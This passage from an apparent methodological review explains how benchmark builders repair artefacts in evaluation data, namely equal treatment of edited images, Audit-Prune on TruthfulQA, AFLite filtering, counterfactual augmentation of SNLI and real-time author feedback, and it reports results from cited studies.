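| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |

Four stronger models all depended on the premises in SNLI, but the word-based classifier was too weak to relate a premise to a hypothesis, so its result would have suggested that the premises are irrelevant. Shao therefore recommends repeating any result near zero with a stronger model. Even a stronger model's result may be inconclusive. In the HotpotQA version where 578 of 600 items have the same label, the three transformers tested had a ΔE of at most 0.002, but a model that always gives the common label would do no worse when the evidence changes.

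A large ΔE can also mislead. When the evidence was shuffled, one model declined to judge almost all of the 2,000 claims from FEVER. It could have done so just by noticing that the passage was about a different subject. A stricter test would swap in a passage about the same subject that supports a different answer.

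## Repairs and what they cost

A benchmark builder who finds an artefact can process every item in the same way, remove items in which the artefact predicts the answer, add items in which it points to a wrong answer, or warn item authors about it while they write. All four repairs weaken the link between the artefact and the answer, but other artefacts may remain, and a repair can introduce new ones.

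### Treating every item the same way

A benchmark builder can add an editing trace to every item that lacks it, so that the trace no longer predicts the answer.

Suppose the task is to decide whether there is a cup on a table. The builder takes 200 photographs of tables without cups and adds a cup to half of them with an inpainting program, which fills in a chosen area of a picture. These programs often compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly smooths even the parts outside that area. A simple test detects this smoothing in 95 of the 100 edited pictures and, by mistake, in 5 of the 100 untouched ones. The builder then runs the untouched pictures through the same program, filling an area of the same size and position with bare table.

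| | Only cup pictures edited | All pictures edited |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a cup that show smoothing | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Pictures without a cup that show smoothing | 5 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Accuracy of the rule "smoothing means a cup" | 95% | 50% |

The treatment has to include every step that could leave a trace. If the builder compressed and rebuilt the cupless pictures but did nothing else to them, the smoothing would be equal, but the border of the filled area would still distinguish the pictures that contain cups.

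Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured how much detectors of edited photographs depend on this smoothing. When they compressed and rebuilt real photographs without editing them, one detector classified 91% as fake. They also built a benchmark of 30,000 sets of three pictures: a real photograph, an inpainted version, and the same inpainted version with the original background restored. All three go through the same JPEG compression, so detectors can't tell them apart by file format. Two commercial detectors were right more than 90% of the time on ordinary inpainting. When the original background was restored, they were right only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the edited area was the same.

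Equalising one property across real and generated images can leave them different in another. The detector from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* was trained on real photographs paired with generated reconstructions of the same scenes, so a picture's subject could not reveal its label. Its accuracy still fell from 97.4% to 81.1% when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the backgrounds, and was only 56% on pictures where the edit covered at most a fifth of the area. This is probably because only the reconstructions had gone through a generator.

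*SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models notice flaws such as malformed fingers, partly applies equal treatment. It starts from a generated scene, regenerates a small area until it contains a visible flaw, and has models judge the same claim about the edited and unedited pictures. Both pictures are synthetic, so the general look of generated images doesn't separate them, but only the edited one has gone through inpainting. *SalArt-VQA* discards attempts that produce no suitable flaw, but a flawless attempt would make a better counterpart than the unedited picture because it has gone through the same steps.

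Equal treatment leaves no item natural. Every photograph in the cup benchmark has lost some fine detail, so a low score could partly reflect a model's difficulty with smoothed pictures. The treatment can also damage the content, as Poisson blending did to pasted kitchen items. It helps little when the inserted feature is itself the target, so builders of model organisms try mixing in other data or merging weights instead.

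### Removing items with Audit-Prune

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, repaired TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current binary-choice version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers measured six surface features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. A simple classifier using only these features was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715. Without the negation features, the AUC was 0.592.

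Their procedure, Audit-Prune, has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on all pairs, and measure its AUC by cross-validation, so that it never trains on the pairs it has to classify.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern, and remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Retrain the classifier, recalculate the scores and repeat until the AUC is at most 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below 0.53.

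The score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δᵢ,f|,

where β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δᵢ,f is the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset. Suppose correct answers tend to have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A pair whose correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher in negations and 1 lower in words scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the difference in words runs against the pattern. A pair whose correct answer has fewer negations but is 1.5 standard deviations longer scores 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Audit-Prune would remove the first pair before the second.

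This left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. Once many of the negations that gave away the answer are gone, other features probably carry more of the signal, and a fixed order can't adjust to that. The remaining answers still contain negations and hedges, but these now point to the wrong answer almost as often as to the right one.

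The ranking of 14 open models on the 476 pairs had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.915 with their ranking on all 790. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and only 8% of them fell below 0.915, so pruning may have changed the ranking slightly more than the loss of items alone would. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that had benefited from the cue should lose its advantage. The models range from the very small distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B, so the result can't be used to infer much about close rankings among leading models.

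Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the full and the pruned set, then tested them on 131 new questions that reverse the cues. In these questions, the false answer has the negations, hedging and extra length, and the true one is a plain statement. The table shows five of the ten classifiers, and all but the last of these use a language model's internal representation of the answers.

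| Classifier | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| The six surface features | 0% | 0% |

Five of the nine classifiers based on language models improved significantly, but the one based on Llama still did worse than guessing. The surface classifier got every question wrong even after training on the pruned set. At an AUC of 0.528, a slight bias remains in the original direction, and a classifier with no other information follows it.

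The main drawback of pruning is that it removes 40% of the items, which raises the standard error from about 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points for a model that scores around 50%. Pruning may also remove good questions, because the true answer to a question about a misconception often has to be "no".

Removing items works only if enough of them don't fit the pattern. In HaluEval's question-answering part, the false answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, and the six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. The concern that style makes its model-written false answers identifiable was therefore justified. Because so few items are exceptions, pruning would probably leave only a small part of the benchmark, and rewriting the answers to similar lengths would be a better repair. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same artefact because 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come from HaluEval.

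### Filtering against a model

Audit-Prune requires a list of suspected cues, whereas adversarial filtering uses a model to find whatever makes items predictable. In AFLite, the best-known version, a language model turns each item into a vector. Many simple classifiers then train on random parts of the data and predict the labels of the items left out. AFLite removes the items whose labels they predict most reliably and repeats the process until few such items remain.

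When Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite to reduce TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, their surface classifier still had an AUC of 0.603. Comparing AFLite with Audit-Prune on this classifier favours Audit-Prune, which balances exactly the features the classifier uses. A classifier that neither method had used would be a fairer test.

AFLite also can't distinguish an item with a telltale cue from one that is easy for legitimate reasons. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used it to filter four test sets with each of 18 language models. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Human annotators had disagreed more often about the items that remained, so part of the added difficulty may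 come from ambiguous or wrongly labelled items.

Filtering also disadvantages the model used as the filter. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 items right, and 12 of their 20 errors are on the same items. If the builder keeps only the items that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0 out of 20 and the second scores 8, although they are equally good. AFLite works less directly, but Phang and colleagues found the same kind of bias. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The rankings also varied with the choice of filtering model, partly because scores close to chance differ little between models.

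Tests on more recent models show that such a filter gives little protection. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed every question it answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. The table gives accuracy without the question, where guessing would score 25%. The figures for removed questions come from a sample of 200.

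| Model | Removed questions | Kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Nova Pro | 64.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% |

Haiku scores below chance because the filter keeps questions on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option. Models that tend to make similar choices are also at a disadvantage, while GPT-5.6 can still answer half of the questions from the options alone. Some of its success probably comes from legal knowledge rather than an artefact. A model that has learned the Civil Code can recognise "minor everyday transactions" as the Code's wording and "various everyday transactions" as an invention. But filters also miss artefacts, as SugarCrepe's did.

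Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below chance, so the options still revealed something about the answer.

Ovcharov contrasts removing items with removing the cue from every item. In a 2026 study of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims, Watson and colleagues deleted the language that revealed the outcome, and the scores hardly fell. When a benchmark builder can delete a cue without damaging the content, doing so avoids both losing items and biasing the benchmark against the model used to filter items.

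### Adding counterexamples

A builder can also keep the telltale items and add others that break the pattern. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this with SNLI. To find telltale word pairs in the hypotheses, Román Jaimes gave each word pair w and label l the score

log n(w, l) · log(P(l | w) / P(l)),

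where n(w, l) is the number of times they occur together. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in hypotheses that contradict the premise. Since a third of all items have that label, the score is about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2. "In the" occurs 33,127 times but has that label only 42% of the time, so it scores about 2.2.

The language model gpt-5-mini then slightly changed the premise of each selected item so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, it edited the premise to move two boys on a trampoline indoors. Two language models, one of them gpt-5-mini itself, had to approve each edit. In the resulting test set of 468 original and 468 edited items, the probability of "contradicts" given a telltale word pair was 0.50, down from between 0.86 and 1.00. The design practically guarantees this drop, because every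 hypothesis occurs twice with different labels.

The hypothesis is still informative at a probability of 0.50. None of the edited items has the label "neither", so that label's share of the set shrinks from a third to a sixth. Hypotheses containing "tall human", which almost always had that label in SNLI, would still have it half the time, three times as often as the average hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model can get at most one item of each pair right, which limits its score to 50%. The one that Román Jaimes tested scored 49.3%, compared with 41.7% for always choosing the same common label. A score so close to the maximum suggests that the hypothesis still indicates which labels are possible, although Román Jaimes treats it as evidence that the cues are gone.

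The counterexamples may also add an artefact, because gpt-5-mini edited only the premises of the added items. A model that can recognise those edits could infer that "nobody is" means "contradicts" when the premise is original and "supports" when it is edited. As with Feng and colleagues' code words, neither the phrase nor the edit gives the answer without the other.

If the word pairs were perfectly reliable and every edit were recognisable, this rule would be right on about 92% of the items, failing only on half of the edited items that began as "neither". The model that Román Jaimes trained on a mixture of these and ordinary items scored 90.3%, so we can't tell from its score whether it learned to compare the sentences or to use the rule. Training a classifier to separate edited from original premises would test whether the edits are recognisable. Having gpt-5-mini also edit the original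 premises, without changing their labels, would treat both sets alike but would require another round of writing and checking.

### Warning authors while they write

Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation*, tried to prevent artefacts with a system, VAIDA. A writer drafts a hypothesis for a given premise, and VAIDA marks it red, yellow or green on seven measures, such as word overlap with the premise and phrases that appear too often with one label. The writer can revise the sentence or let the system suggest replacements one word at a time. A reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects the item.

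In a study with 23 writers and 8 reviewers, the level of artefacts fell by 45.8% overall, and by 71.7% in the round where reviewers also used TextFooler, a program that changes words to mislead a model. These reductions seem to have been measured on the same index that participants saw while working, so they may not extend to cues outside the index. Language models also did worse on the new items, but this could be because some labels were wrong rather than because the items were harder.

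The feedback saves items that a filter would discard, but takes more labour. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that a large project would need at least 30 annotators to give writers a decision within 24 hours. Their own study produced only 345 items, and they left a full-scale trial for later. When a language model writes the items, a program can run such checks on every draft. Namjoo and colleagues recommend building automatic audits into benchmark creation, whether people or models write the items.

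### Repairing the set or adding natural items

A repaired synthetic set keeps the builder's control over the answers, and repairs by equal treatment or counterexamples also keep its size. But the builder can repair only the cues that someone has found. Natural items have not gone through the construction procedure, so scores on them can be compared with scores on the synthetic items without a list of suspected cues. However, natural items are usually harder to label and differ from the synthetic items in other ways, so a gap between the two scores could also reflect a difference in difficulty.

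*Is This Edit Correct?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for image-editing models, includes both kinds of check. The benchmark's builders recreated the synthetic source images with a different generator, and the ranking of the editing models stayed largely the same. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one generator's peculiarities, but both generators could leave the same artefacts in their images. The builders also compared the models on matched examples with real images, which avoids that problem. But they present those examples as qualitative evidence, and individual cases can't confirm a ranking.

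A natural comparison set can be smaller than the synthetic set and still be useful, but a handful of items is too few. For a model that scores around 50%, it takes about 400 natural items for a gap of 5 percentage points to be twice the standard error, even if the synthetic set is large enough that its own error is negligible. Overlap weighting also needs natural items, but they don't need known answers.

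Natural items with known answers are very scarce in some fields, such as causal discovery and the auditing of language models, so the builder has to rely mainly on repairs and the few natural cases available. Where people can label natural items at a reasonable cost, as with photographs of tables, labelling a few hundred is probably a better use of resources than another round of filtering, because natural items can reveal a problem that no one thought to look for.
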